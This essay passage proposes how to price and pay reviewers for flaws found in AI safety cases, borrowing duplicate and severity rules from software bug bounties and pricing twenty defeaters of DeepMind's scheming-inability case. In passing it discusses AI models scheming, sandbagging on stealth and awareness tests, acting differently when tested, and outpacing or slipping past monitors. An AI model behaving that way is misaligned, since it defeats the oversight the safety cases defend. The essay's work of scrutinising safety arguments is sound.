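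Their drone example shows why a scheme would need something stricter. The drone's collision-avoidance system sometimes wavered between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card rates the severity as "Moderate-to-High" because this delayed evasive action by more than 1.5 seconds in two of eight test flights, breaking a two-second limit. But a delay of 1.6 seconds wouldn't break a two-second limit by itself, and elsewhere the card gives the frequency as 15% of 100 missions, not two in eight. These are small problems in a record that engineers keep for their own use, but both sides would argue about them if $5,000 depended on the rating.

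The number of affected nodes, which Gohar and colleagues also suggest as a rough guide to severity, is a poor basis for payment. A defeater attached to a piece of test evidence affects every claim above it, which may be six or seven nodes, while one attached to the top claim affects a single node and may be much worse. The developer could also change the count by redrawing the diagram.

A better way to score severity would be to delete the disputed node and reread the case. The defeater is severe if the top claim no longer has enough support, and less severe if another branch of the argument still supports that claim. Under the propagation rules in Assurance 2.0, any unsupported node beneath the top claim unsettles it, so a person has to make this distinction.

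The best example of such judgements is in the August 2026 paper on understanding, where Barrett and colleagues list eighteen defeaters of their fictional robotics company's safety case and rate the severity of each. They rate ten "Moderate" and five "High". The other three ratings depend on the part of the case. For example, a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. They rate this defeater high for the branch about the model's inability to scheme, but inapplicable to the branches about controls. They explain that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an argument from inability alone, but matter less in a case that relies mainly on controls.

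Before counting a second branch as support, the adjudicator has to check that it would not fail for the same reason as the first. Two branches that rest on the same kind of test should count as one. Another of the eighteen defeaters concerns this problem in the company's code oversight, which combines four properties that are sufficient only if no failure affects two of them at once.

Several of the severity entries also mention repair. One calls a defeater moderate because it is a "definitional gap which can be closed", and another rates a defeater high but says that more evidence or better arguments can't solve it. Knowing whether a repair needs new wording, new evidence or a changed system is useful, but the price shouldn't depend on the kind of repair. Narrowing a top claim takes one sentence but can show that a company has no argument for what it is about to do, while replacing a monitor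 may cost millions and barely change the risk. CVSS 4.0 treats the effort of responding to a flaw as a Supplemental metric, which people can record without changing the score. A scheme for defeaters could treat repair the same way.

It is harder to decide how the strength of the reviewer's case should affect the price. The adjudicator has already found that the defeater meets the standard of proof, and reducing the price for remaining uncertainty would penalise conceptual objections a second time. But the price should reflect what the reviewer has established, because showing that a claim is false is worse for the developer than showing that it lacks support.

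The harm that the safety case guards against should affect the prices. It is usually the same for every defeater of one top claim, so it can't help rank them, but a safety case about an accident that could kill hundreds of people should have higher prices in every band than one about lost data.

That leaves two questions for the adjudicator, and a possible set of bands:

- Low: without the node, the written case still supports the decision comfortably.
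- Medium: it still does, but only because of one remaining branch.
- High: it no longer does.
- Critical: the reviewer has shown that a claim on which the decision depends is false.

In the coding agent example, the Saturday log entry would be Critical because it shows that staff don't halt every flagged session within ten minutes. The replaced monitor and the objection that ten minutes is too long would both be High. If a reviewer then stole a password within ten minutes, that objection would become Critical, so a demonstration would increase the reward but wouldn't be required.

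Raters would still disagree, so three adjudicators could each choose a band independently, and the scheme could pay the average of the three prices. On the invented list, two votes for High and one for Critical would earn $10,000. Averaging is valid because the gaps between dollar amounts, unlike those between severity bands, have a definite size. It would also give both sides less reason to appeal borderline ratings.

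Small doubts need one more rule because they add up. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) sort residual doubts into significant, minor and negligible. They define risk as likelihood multiplied by cost, and for now they leave the ratings to expert judgement. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold for concern by itself, so the developer must deal with it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many together may exceed it. In their example, software that searches code for errors raises some alarms it can't settle, which fallible people have to review. Ten such alarms might be acceptable, but not a hundred. If a reviewer shows that a developer has accepted a hundred minor doubts of the same kind, the scheme should rate them together as one finding, because that finding is more important than a hundred Low defeaters.

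### One defeater in two safety cases

DeepMind's case assumes that oversight works as well on AI agents as on people. The fictional robotics company's case inherited this assumption. One of the eighteen defeaters is that the assumption lacked evidence and that AI agents differ from people in speed and volume of output. Barrett and colleagues withdrew the assumption from the company's case, planned new controls to replace it, and rated the defeater "low at the case level". Nobody has published a severity for this defeater in DeepMind's case, so the ratings in that column are illustrative.

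| Question | DeepMind's case | Robotics company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the top claim lose its support if this node falls? | Yes | No |
| Do other branches support the top claim? | No | Yes, code oversight and physical limits on the robots |
| What harm does the case guard against? | Over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, by the reviewers' definition | Over $10 million in losses, any death or more than one casualty |
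| What has the reviewer shown? | The assumption is unsupported | The assumption is unsupported |
| What does a repair need? | Evidence that oversight works as well on AI agents | New controls, which the plan includes |
| Band | High | Low |

A defeater's severity therefore depends on the particular safety case, so a reviewer couldn't reuse one developer's rating for another. The company's Low rating also depends on work that nobody has done. Its case lists the evidence for code oversight as still to be gathered, and the defeater about shared failures is open and rated high. If the new controls didn't work, the old defeater would be as serious as before. An adjudicator should count another branch of the argument as support only if its evidence exists.

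### Pricing by value

Severity bands rank defeaters but don't determine how much to pay for each one. One way to set the payment is to estimate the expected harm that finding the defeater prevents. This is (p₀ − p₁) × L, where p₀ is the probability of harm if nobody finds the defeater, p₁ is the probability after the developer has acted on it, and L is the loss if the harm occurs.

The robotics company's top claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Suppose a reviewer shows that the monitor has been replaced, the true probability is 1 in 1,000, and a repair brings it down to the target, a reduction of 0.0009. Multiplying that reduction by the company's $10 million threshold values the finding at $9,000. With the $1 billion threshold the reviewers used for DeepMind, the same reduction is worth $900,000.

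The formula is correct, but hardly anyone can estimate its inputs. If the true probability had been 1 in 100, the finding would be worth $99,000 at the lower threshold. If it had been 1 in 5,000, the finding would be worth only $1,000. No test of an AI agent can reliably distinguish these two probabilities. One of the eighteen defeaters is that the company never derived its 1 in 10,000 target or assessed its confidence in that target.

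Bloomfield and Rushby derive an upper bound on the probability that a claim is false. The bound is the sum of three probabilities: that the argument leaves something out, that its evidence is faulty, and that one of its reasoning steps doesn't apply. If these are 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.1%, the claim has at most a 0.4% chance of being false. Using the bound to price an objection could greatly overstate the objection's value, because the derivation treats the claim as false whenever any of the doubts is correct. Suppose a reviewer raises a new objection that is 30% likely to be right. The bound rises to 30.4%, and multiplying the increase by a $10 million loss would value the objection at $3 million, even though the claim could still be almost certainly true for other reasons.

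The value of a finding also depends on who bears the loss, because a developer counts only the damage it would have to pay for. If a $1 billion accident would cost the developer only $50 million, the developer would value a finding at a twentieth of what the public would. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to contribute to the prize money.

### Pricing by supply

The other approach is to set the reward high enough that a competent reviewer will do the work. If the work takes h hours, the reviewer's time is worth w an hour, and the chance of being paid is s, the reward has to be at least hw/s.

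Checking the monitor's version records might take eight hours. At $150 an hour and with an even chance of success, the reward has to be $2,400 to cover the reviewer's time on average. A proper argument against the analogy between agents and employees might take 80 hours. With a one-in-four chance of acceptance, the reward would have to be $48,000. A cautious reviewer would want more in both cases, because most people prefer a guaranteed wage to a gamble with the same average payout.

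Reviewers seldom know in advance which band a finding will reach, so they have to consider the whole price list. Suppose a reviewer using the invented list expects a 5% chance of Critical, a 15% chance of High, a 20% chance of Medium and a 60% chance of nothing. The expected reward is $1,000 + $750 + $200 = $1,950, which pays for 13 hours at $150 an hour. That is enough to attract somebody to check version records, but not to spend two weeks examining an analogy. To attract somebody to do the longer job, the prices would have to be about six times as high, or the scheme would have to pay for some of the time in advance.

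The two methods can give very different answers. For the employee analogy, the table assumes that a repair would reduce the probability of harm by 1 in 100,000.

| Invented finding | Loss | Price by value | Price by supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced monitor | $1 billion | $900,000 | $2,400 |
| Replaced monitor | $10 million | $9,000 | $2,400 |
| Employee analogy | $10 million | $100 | $48,000 |

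In the top row, the price by value is 375 times the price by supply, while in the bottom row the price by supply is 480 times the price by value. The two prices differ so much because they have no inputs in common. A reviewer can prevent a disaster by reading records for a day, or spend months on careful philosophy to correct an argument that would not have hurt anybody.

The price by supply is a floor because no competent reviewer will work for less, and the price by value is a ceiling because a finding bought for more would cost more than it saves. When the ceiling is below the floor, as in the bottom row, the scheme shouldn't offer to pay for the finding unless the public's losses or later uses of the argument raise the finding's value.

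When the ceiling is far above the floor, prices should stay fairly near the floor. If the price for the replaced monitor were $900,000, 750 reviewers could each spend eight hours on the same records and still break even on average if only one of them were paid. That would put 6,000 hours into a one-day check, and judging 750 claims at the earlier figure of $450 each would cost another $337,500. A sensible scheme would set each band's price from the hours such findings usually take. When the possible harm is greater, it would raise all the prices by a modest factor, perhaps two or five, because multiplying them by 100 to match a loss 100 times larger would mostly pay for duplicated effort.

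### When the argument fails but the belief survives

Pricing a defeater by its value is awkward when the defeater ruins an argument but people still accept the conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. If the risk was already low, finding the argument's faults prevented no harm from that model, so the formula values finding them at zero.

Reviewers should be paid something for a defeater that breaks the argument even if people still believe the conclusion, because a safety case offers reasons as well as a conclusion. Anyone who still believes the conclusion must have some other reason. If the developer can write that reason down and support it with evidence, it belongs in the case, and the developer would be adding it because of the defeater. If the developer can't, its confidence depended on the broken argument more than it realised.

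A developer may also reuse a faulty argument for a more capable model. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this, and that relying on the argument would then add 1 in 10,000 to the probability of a $1 billion loss. Correcting the argument now is worth 0.2 × 0.0001 × $1 billion, or $20,000, even though the correction makes today's model no safer. These figures are invented, but reuse is plausible, since DeepMind meant its case to cover the tested models' immediate successors.

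Adjudicators should therefore rate only the written case and ignore whatever else they believe. METR's main objections to the February report would probably be High on this test, because METR would have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. The miscounted survey answer would be Low, because correcting it would leave the argument about as strong as before. A developer can avoid paying $5,000 for a criticism that changes nobody's mind by putting its better reason for the conclusion in the case from the start.

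METR's October review is harder to score because the limited capability it relied on was also one of the claims in Anthropic's report. METR's objections to the arguments about safeguards and alignment would therefore be scored only Medium, since one branch still supported the conclusion. That score is fair for the models of July 2026 but probably not for their successors, because limited capability is the branch most likely to fail. The scheme could pay the Medium price of $1,000 at once and the remaining $4,000 if the developer stopped relying on limited capability within two years without having repaired the other arguments. This would give reviewers a reason to examine safeguards before they were needed, and the developer a reason to repair them in time.

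## What is owed for duplicate, partial and already known findings?

A price for each defeater is useful only if people can agree on what counts as a single defeater. With software they usually can, because a flaw is in particular lines of code and the repair changes those lines. A fault in an argument is harder to locate. Suppose the fictional company with the coding agent replaced its monitor and never repeated any tests. One reviewer objects that the 500 planted attempts tested the old monitor. Another says that subclaim A has no current evidence, a third that the company doesn't control changes to its safeguards, and a fourth that the whole safety case describes last spring's system. These objections could count as one fault or four, a difference of $15,000 at the invented price of $5,000 for a High finding.

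Even careful reviewers can record the same finding twice in a single list. DeepMind's reviewers entered the same doubt about test results once for stealth and once for situational awareness.

### When two defeaters are the same

An adjudicator could treat two defeaters as duplicates if they attack the same node, have the same root cause, or can be answered by the same repair. Code4rena's judges combined cause and repair. They treated findings as duplicates if they shared a root cause, and tested this by asking whether a reasonable fix for that cause would make both unexploitable. *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*, a guide from Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other firms, uses repair alone, so a finding that resembles an earlier one but needs a separate change is a separate finding.

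These tests mostly agree about code, but they can disagree about a safety case, as two pairs of invented defeaters show.

| Pair of defeaters | Same node? | Same root cause? | Same repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 planted attempts tested the old monitor. The 40 drills used alerts from the old monitor. | No | Yes, nobody repeats tests after a change | No, the company needs new attempts and new drills |
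| The 500 planted attempts tested the old monitor. All 500 used the same route to the internet. | Yes | No | Possibly, as one better test would answer both |

Counting defeaters by node is simple, but the result depends on how the developer drew its diagram, and a developer could merge ten nodes into one to save money. Counting by root cause is also unreliable, because people can always trace a cause further back. The two defeaters in the second pair have separate immediate causes, for example, but someone could attribute both to the company being careless about testing.

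Repair seems the best test of whether findings are duplicates, but a developer can choose a repair that covers almost everything. A software company with ten separate flaws of one type, for example, may put a filter in front of its application to block attacks on all of them, then offer to pay for only one finding. Bugcrowd tells companies to count the changes needed in the underlying code instead. Weakening the top claim of a safety case works like the filter. If the company promises only that it will "usually" stop the agent in time, that one change answers a dozen defeaters.

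The adjudicator should therefore ask whether the smallest adequate repair for the earlier defeater, with the top claim left alone, would also answer the later one. By this test both pairs in the table are separate findings. (A defeater that says the top claim is too wide needs an exception, because there a narrower claim is the proper repair.)

Whether a report is a duplicate can depend on which defeater arrives first. A reviewer might show that the company's procedures don't require new tests after a change. A proper repair would include repeating the tests the company missed, so a later report about the 500 attempts would be a duplicate. If the report about the 500 attempts came first, repeating them would not fix the procedures, so the report about procedures would be new. This favours general findings, which is reasonable if the reviewer has substantiated them. But "the evidence may be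 out of date" should not count as a finding, because every later report of a specific stale test would then be a duplicate.

One lapse can also show up at twenty nodes, each needing its own repair. Bugcrowd gives the example of a website with 50 pages, none of them protected against forged requests. The company can probably protect them all with one change, so it owes one payment. If only five of the 50 pages lacked protection, the company would owe five payments. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* recommend a compromise for widespread faults, paying the first three reports in full and then a single bonus for the rest. The number three is arbitrary, but some cap like this would stop a reviewer from earning $100,000 for one forgotten retest.

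Objections to an inference are the hardest to sort into duplicates and distinct findings. One reviewer might object to the analogy between agents and employees because agents have no jobs to lose, and another because agents run as hundreds of copies. The company could answer one objection but not the other, or it could drop the analogy and dispose of both, and nobody knows which until it acts. HackerOne's standards treat a way around a completed fix as a new flaw that earns a new bounty, which suggests a solution. The two reviewers could share one payment at first. If the company then repaired the analogy but left one objection unanswered, the reviewer who raised it would receive the rest of the full price.

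### The first reviewer or all of them

When an adjudicator decides that several reviewers found the same defeater, the simplest rule is to pay only the first to report it. Bugcrowd's *Earning Cash Rewards* states this rule for its bounties, and HackerOne classes any report of an already reported flaw as a duplicate. The developer needs only one report, and under this rule a reviewer can't gain by sending the same one from several accounts.

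But the rule rewards speed. Google's security team admits in *Duplicates* that researchers sometimes lose weeks of work because somebody else reported the same flaw slightly earlier, on one occasion by seconds. Such a race would be worse for arguments than for software flaws. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer needed $48,000 to make the employee analogy worth working on. If there is an even chance that somebody else will report the objection first, the price has to double to $96,000. Reviewers would respond by submitting a thin version of the objection on the second day.

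Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* reduces the pressure to report first by splitting the bounty among people who report the same flaw within 72 hours. If their reports differ in quality, Mozilla splits the amount that the weaker report deserves and pays extra for the better one.

Audit contests went further and shared the reward among everyone who found a flaw before the deadline. With w for the weight of the finding and n for the number of people who reported it, the usual formula gave each of them

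w × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ / n

points, and each researcher's points determined their share of the prize pool. Code4rena set w at 10 for a high-severity flaw and 3 for a medium one. It later lowered the 0.9 to 0.85, the figure in Code4rena's *Awarding*, the last rules it published before it announced its closure. For a high-severity flaw, leaving out the bonus for the best report, the points are:

| Reports | Each, at 0.9 | Total, at 0.9 | Each, at 0.85 | Total, at 0.85 |
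|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.25 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.41 | 7.2 |

Code4rena reduces the total points for a flaw as the number of reports rises, to discourage people from entering under several names. If only one person finds a flaw, they get 10 points for reporting it from one account, 9 in total from two and 8.1 from three.

### When a second account pays

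Drastic Watermelon (2025) pointed out in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* that the protection fails as soon as anyone else has found the same flaw. Two honest finders get 4.5 points each. If one of them also reports from a second account, each of the three reports earns 2.7 points, so the cheat gets 5.4 and the honest finder gets 2.7. The extra report shrinks the total by a tenth but raises the cheat's share from half to two thirds.

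More generally, let r be the factor in the formula (0.9 or 0.85) and m the number of other people who have reported the flaw. Opening a second account multiplies a finder's points by

2r(m + 1)/(m + 2).

With m = 0 this is r, so the finder loses by cheating. With m = 1 it is 4r/3, so the finder gains unless r is 0.75 or less. As m grows the multiplier approaches 2r, so cheating is unprofitable in every case only if r is one half or less. But at one half, two honest finders would get 2.5 points each and three would get 0.83 each, which is a harsh penalty for having the same idea. Code4rena's change to 0.85 reduced the gain from cheating without removing it. A finder with one honest rival can still go from 4.25 points to 4.8 by cheating.

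Cheats also have to guess whether anyone else has found the flaw, because splitting a unique finding loses money. Drastic Watermelon notes that judges remove this guesswork if they label duplicates while a contest is still running. The guide credits the contests' resistance to cheating mainly to practical obstacles, such as identity checks, tax forms and recognisable writing styles, rather than to the formula.

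Platforms don't always apply the formula they print. Cantina, another company that runs audit contests, says that two finders of a high-severity flaw get 4.5 points each and three get 2.7, which matches the table. But its printed formula, 10/(1 + 0.8(n − 1)), gives 5.6 and 3.8. Under that formula, a sole finder would gain by opening a second account, since two reports would earn 11.1 points instead of 10. HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules* still use 0.9, but their worked example divides by the number of finders twice, so the only finder of one flaw gets about $23,255 from a $40,000 pool instead of about $14,760. A scheme for defeaters should test its formula on a few examples before using it to set fees.

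Steep discounts may also discourage researchers from reporting an obvious and serious flaw, because they expect many others to report it. Zellic's *Introducing V12*, which announces the AI auditing tool that Code4rena ran, describes a contest with only two high-severity flaws, one of which 69 of the 323 researchers reported. At a factor of 0.9, those 69 people would share less than a hundredth of a point in total, while the only finder of a medium flaw would get 3. In a safety case, every reviewer might likewise leave it to somebody else to report that the monitor had been replaced.

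Splitting the full price equally would work better for defeaters. Two reviewers who reported the same High finding would get $2,500 each, and a sole finder would gain nothing by opening a second account. A reviewer with an honest rival could still gain by opening one, somewhat more than under the 0.9 formula, so the scheme's operators would have to know who the reviewers are. They usually would, because reviewers have to sign an agreement to see confidential evidence. Friends could still submit each other's findings, but no formula with a mild discount prevents that either.

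The scheme could collect defeaters in rounds of about two weeks. Reviewers who submit the same defeater in a round would split the price, and nobody would be told about duplicates until the round closes. Anyone who submits it in a later round would not be paid. The adjudicator should still record independent duplicates, because the amount of overlap helps estimate how many faults nobody has found.

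Credit without money can cause trouble too. HackerOne gives points for the first five duplicates of a flaw under its *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program*. Bugcrowd also gave points for duplicates, until it noticed that a few researchers were submitting large numbers of easy, minor findings to collect points. It then announced new rules in *Changes to Submission Points Allocation*. Harmless doubts about a safety case would be even easier to produce in large numbers.

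### Half a finding

Some reviewers will correctly identify only part of a defeater. At Code4rena, a researcher earned full credit for identifying the root cause of a flaw and demonstrating the worst damage it could do. A judge could cut the credit for a less complete duplicate to 75%, 50% or 25%, and could reject a report that missed the root cause.

The details of such a rule affect whether reviewers gain from discrediting each other's reports. According to Code4rena's *Historical info*, until April 2024 reducing one finder's award did not change what others received for the same flaw. In its example, three finders would have received $1,300, $1,000 and $1,000. When the judge cut the last two to 25%, they got $250 each and the finder with the best report still got $1,300. Code4rena later changed the rule so that the total for the flaw stayed the same and the finders divided it in proportion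 to their credit. In its current example with three full reports, the best one earns 3.13 points. If the other two dropped to 25%, it would earn 5.74. This gave finders a reason to persuade the judge that their rivals' reports were incomplete. The older rule is better for defeaters, because disputes over arguments are already long and the newer rule gives reviewers a reason to prolong them.

Partial findings about a safety case would mostly be of three kinds, and they don't all deserve a percentage.

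A reviewer may raise a doubt without supporting it, for example by asking whether anyone has retested the monitor. The reviewer should earn nothing for the question alone, though the company still has to answer it.

A reviewer may also find a correct defeater but misjudge its severity. Code4rena reduced awards for researchers who missed the worst consequence of a flaw, and could reject reports that clearly exaggerated the severity. That is too strict for safety cases, where a reviewer may not have access to the logs that show how bad the problem is. The adjudicators choose the severity band anyway, so they can pay according to that band.

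Denomas' *HackerOne Process*, a copy of the procedure that the software company GitLab follows for its bounty, includes a rule for leads that someone else completes. If a duplicate shows that a flaw does more damage than the original report established, the later researcher receives the difference between the two awards. In the coding agent's case, a reviewer who properly argues that ten minutes is long enough to steal a password has a High finding and gets $5,000. If another reviewer then steals one in eight minutes, the finding rises to Critical and that reviewer gets the remaining $15,000. The developer pays $20,000 in total, the same amount it would have owed one person for doing both.

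This may be unfair to the person who had the idea, if carrying out the theft was routine. In its standards, HackerOne advises companies to reward an earlier report retroactively when a later one shows that it was part of a more serious attack. An adjudicator could be allowed to move up to a quarter of the difference, here $3,750, to the reviewer who supplied the lead. Without some such payment, reviewers will not share their unfinished ideas.

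### What the developer already knew

Bounties rarely pay for flaws that the developer has already listed, because reviewers could otherwise copy the list and claim payment for it. But if every listed doubt is excluded, a developer saves money by listing as many doubts as possible, as broadly as it can.

Code4rena's *Kakarot audit details* (2024), for a contest with a $170,000 prize pool, declared everything in its section on known issues ineligible for awards. The entries included "Front-end components" and "Infrastructure", which were probably meant to limit the scope of the contest, but they show how much a single word can rule out. If a safety case listed "test conditions may differ from deployment" as a known issue, that would cover the replaced monitor, the single route to the internet and any drill that was too easy. The company would save $15,000 if it pays $5,000 for each of those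 findings.

A blanket exclusion of known findings would also have removed half of the twenty defeaters of DeepMind's case, some of them serious. But paying in full for every listed doubt would be a mistake, because a developer that listed ten weaknesses would owe more than one that listed none, and developers would stop listing them.

A fairer rule would exclude an entry from payment only if it is specific and answered. The entry would have to name the node and the reason for doubt precisely enough that a stranger could tell whether a new submission raised the same doubt. The developer would also have to refute the doubt with evidence or explain why the risk is acceptable. "AI agents may work too fast for their overseers" is specific enough, but without an estimate of the risk or a reason to accept it, it would stay open to reviewers. An adjudicator should check the list before reviewers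 start work, so they know which entries are excluded.

Checking the answers costs money, and developers will write bad ones. Reviewers should therefore earn the difference in price between the two ratings if they prove that an accepted doubt is worse than the developer stated. Suppose the company admits that it replaced the monitor, says that only the format of the reports has changed, and rates the remaining doubt Low. A reviewer then shows that the new monitor misses attempts to reach the internet. Subclaim A is false, the finding is Critical, and the reviewer gets $20,000 minus $200, or $19,800. The company could have reduced that payment only by admitting in its safety case that the doubt was serious, which the scheme should encourage.

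The exclusion for known issues should also expire. Code4rena normally excluded findings from earlier audits, especially those the code's owner had decided not to fix. But if the owner had confirmed a flaw and should reasonably have fixed it by then, the judge could pay a researcher for finding it again. Similarly, a company that promises to repeat its 500 attempts by March should lose the exclusion in April if it hasn't done so.

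### Duplicates that nobody outside can check

A developer can also say that it already knew about a problem privately. Zellic reported a bug that V12 had found in a contract belonging to Pendle, a financial software project. The contract was live on several networks but not in use. Pendle replied that the finding duplicated an internally known issue it had not yet published. Zellic accepted this and took the reply as confirmation that the bug was real. Pendle may well have been telling the truth, but an outsider cannot verify this, and a reviewer counting on the fee would have been less satisfied with the reply.

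The same problem arises between researchers. When a company closes a report as a duplicate, HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* lets the company decide whether the researcher may read the original. If the company refuses, the researcher gets only a report number.

Researchers who contest a decision often win. HackerOne told TechTarget that it had ruled for the researcher in 74% of valid mediation requests that year, and at the same rate in 2021. The figure is weak evidence of how often companies misjudge duplicates, because it also covers disputes about severity and late payment, and HackerOne decided which requests were valid. Still, it suggests that companies' first decisions need checking.

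For a safety case, the developer could give the adjudicator a dated list of all its private doubts before the review begins. Only doubts on that list could count as known, and the adjudicator could check submissions against it without showing either side the other's text. The developer would need some time to find flaws in recent changes itself. Mozilla gives its staff seven days to find a flaw in newly added code before outsiders can claim a bounty for it, and a week or two would be reasonable after a developer revises its safety case.

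### Excluding what a machine finds first

Audit contests had another way to avoid paying many people for the same easy finding. In Code4rena's "bot races", automated tools competed during the first hour of a contest for 10% of the prize pool. Code4rena then shared the best tool's report with all the researchers, who could earn nothing for flaws already in it. It later replaced the race with V12, a tool made by Zellic, which owned Code4rena. The company running the contests therefore also supplied the tool whose findings were excluded from payment.

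The number of flaws left for reviewers to claim depends heavily on which AI tool sets the baseline. Ackee Blockchain's *Wake Arena* reports how many of 94 high-severity flaws from past contests several AI systems found. A plain version of Anthropic's Opus model found 21, V12 found 41, and Ackee's own Wake Arena 3.1 found 63. Ackee was advertising its product, and the models may have seen some of the flaws in training. Still, a contest would have left 73 flaws for people to claim if it had used Opus as its baseline, and 31 if it had used Wake Arena 3.1. The previous version of Wake Arena, tested only four months earlier, had found 43, so a baseline from last winter is a poor guide to what a reviewer can find with AI today.

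Models have been able to write defeaters for some time. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Khakzad Shahandashti (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo understood the notation of eliminative argumentation well and could produce a diverse range of defeaters. The thesis scored them by how closely they resembled reference defeaters and how reasonable they seemed. Neither score measures whether a defeater is correct, which takes the most work to establish. Today's models are far stronger and can also investigate a doubt if given the records.

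Reviewers who use similar models will submit similar defeaters. If forty people split $5,000 for the same High finding, each would get $125, and the adjudicator would have to read forty versions of it. AgentArena, a contest for AI agents, deals with this by starting a high-severity finding at a weight of 16 and subtracting one for every duplicate, according to Nethermind's *Reward Distribution*. Running the models once, before reviewers start, would be cheaper and would spare reviewers from submitting duplicates and the adjudicator from reading them.

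A baseline of doubts is more dangerous than a baseline of software flaws, though. V12 reports a particular bug, which someone can check. A model's list of plausible doubts about every node would rule out payment for almost anything a reviewer could later prove. The scheme should hold the model to the same standard as the reviewers. If the model's list only includes the doubt that nobody has retested the monitor, a reviewer who produces version records that don't match should be paid in full. If the model has already found those records and shown the mismatch, the defeater belongs in the baseline and the reviewer gets nothing.

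The adjudicator should choose the models, since a developer could pick a weak critic to get a clean report or a verbose one to get a long list of exclusions. The list should also be final before anyone starts work. Otherwise a reviewer could spend 80 hours on the employee analogy and lose the fee because a model released in the meantime found the same defeater.

As models improve, the baseline will include more of the easier findings. Reviewers will spend longer looking for the rest and succeed less often, so prices would have to rise. Part of the remaining work would probably be checking the developer's replies to the model's objections. A company that has to answer 300 objections will answer some of them carelessly, and a reviewer who proves that one of those answers is wrong has found something that was not on the model's list.

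## What would the payments come to on a real case, and what would they show?

At the invented prices used so far, the twenty defeaters of DeepMind's safety case would have earned the reviewers between about $32,000 and $75,000, depending on the rules for known and duplicate findings. At $150 an hour, the reviewers' work would have cost about $96,000. All these figures are illustrative, and the payments assume that an adjudicator would uphold all twenty defeaters, none of which has been adjudicated.

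### Pricing the twenty defeaters

The prices are $200 for a Low defeater, $1,000 for Medium, $5,000 for High and $20,000 for Critical. The bands depend on the structure of DeepMind's argument, which is that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. Any defeater that breaks the first premise is High, because the argument as written would no longer support its conclusion. A fault in one set of tests is Medium, because the other set can still show that the model lacks an ability. A fault shared by both sets is High.

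The defeaters and their labels come from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, while the bands and reasons are illustrative.

| Label | Defeater | Did DeepMind note it? | Band | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1-1 | The top claim covers more than scheming | No | High | The argument doesn't reach the claim |
| D1.1-1 | Stealth without awareness may be enough | No | High | Breaks "needs both" |
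| D1.1-2 | Awareness without stealth may be enough | No | High | Breaks "needs both" |
| D1.1-3 | The model's surroundings may lower both thresholds | No | High | Breaks "needs both" |
| D1.1.2-2 | Leaked passwords or broad access may replace awareness | No | High | Breaks "needs both" |
| D1.1.2-3 | Experts don't agree on how much awareness harm requires | No | Medium | One cited source still supports a need for some |
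| D1.1.1.1-1 | Another superhuman skill may replace stealth | Yes | High | Breaks "needs both" |
| D1.1.1.1-2 | AI may act too fast for its overseers | Yes | High | Breaks "needs both" |
| D1.1.1.1-3 | AI may have more opportunities for harm than people | Yes | High | Breaks "needs both" |
| D1.1.1.2-1 | DeepMind gave no evidence that oversight works | No | High | The need for stealth rests on it |
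| D1.1.1.3-1 | Oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of people | Yes | High | The need for stealth rests on it |
| D1.1.1.3-2 | The developer may economise on oversight | Yes | High | The need for stealth rests on it |
| D1.2.1.1-1 | The stealth tests may be too hard or too specific | Yes | Medium | The awareness tests remain |
| D1.2.1.1-2 | The stealth tests mainly covered the model by itself | No | High | The awareness tests have the same gap |
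| D1.2.1.2-1 | The model may have underperformed on the stealth tests | Yes | High | It may have done so on the awareness tests too |
| D1.2.1.2-2 | The human results used for comparison are few and noisy | Yes | Medium | The awareness tests remain |
| D1.2.2-2 | The pass mark for awareness is arbitrary | No | Low | The model failed most of these tests anyway |
| D1.2.2.1-1 | The awareness tests may be too hard or too specific | Yes | Medium | The stealth tests remain |
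| D1.2.2.1-2 | The awareness tests are nearly all alike | No | Medium | The stealth tests remain |
| D1.2.2.2-1 | The model may have underperformed on the awareness tests | Yes | High | It may have done so on the stealth tests too |

That makes fourteen defeaters rated High, five Medium and one Low. The bands hardly distinguish between them, because the argument has so little redundancy that most of them seriously weaken it. A developer that added a second, independent argument for the same conclusion would lower most of the ratings and so pay reviewers less.

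Three pairs of entries overlap. The reviewers recommend the same repair for D1.1-1 and D1.1-2, which is to show that the model lacks both abilities. They also recommend a single repair for the doubts about speed and opportunity, and the two entries about underperformance repeat each other. Merging the pairs removes three payments of $5,000 each.

Four person-months of review, at 160 hours a month, is 640 hours, which costs $96,000 at $150 an hour.

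| Rule | Findings paid | Total | Share of the review's cost | Per hour of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every entry | 20 | $75,200 | 78% | $118 |
| Merge shared causes | 17 | $60,200 | 63% | $94 |
| Exclude known issues | 10 | $37,200 | 39% | $58 |
| Exclude known issues and merge | 9 | $32,200 | 34% | $50 |

Reviewers would have lost money under every rule. Under the strictest rule, prices would have to be about three times as high to cover their time. This comparison makes the scheme look a little worse than it is, because only two of the six reviewers compiled the list and the 640 hours included a lot of other work.

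If the scheme excludes only the known issues that a developer has answered, reviewers could still have claimed payment for DeepMind's ten, which accounts for the $28,000 difference between the second row and the last. They would have had to substantiate each issue, however. For several of the ten, the published entry does little more than restate DeepMind's own doubt and suggest a repair, which shouldn't earn $5,000.

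### How much one rating matters

The most money would depend on the dispute over D1.1.1.2-1, the missing evidence for oversight. The reviewers also argued, citing the CrowdStrike accident, that DeepMind's claim about human oversight is false. If the adjudicator agreed, the defeater would become Critical and earn another $15,000. That one decision would raise the strictest total by nearly half, from $32,200 to $47,200. If the prices chosen by three adjudicators were averaged instead, two votes for High and one for Critical would bring the total to $37,200.

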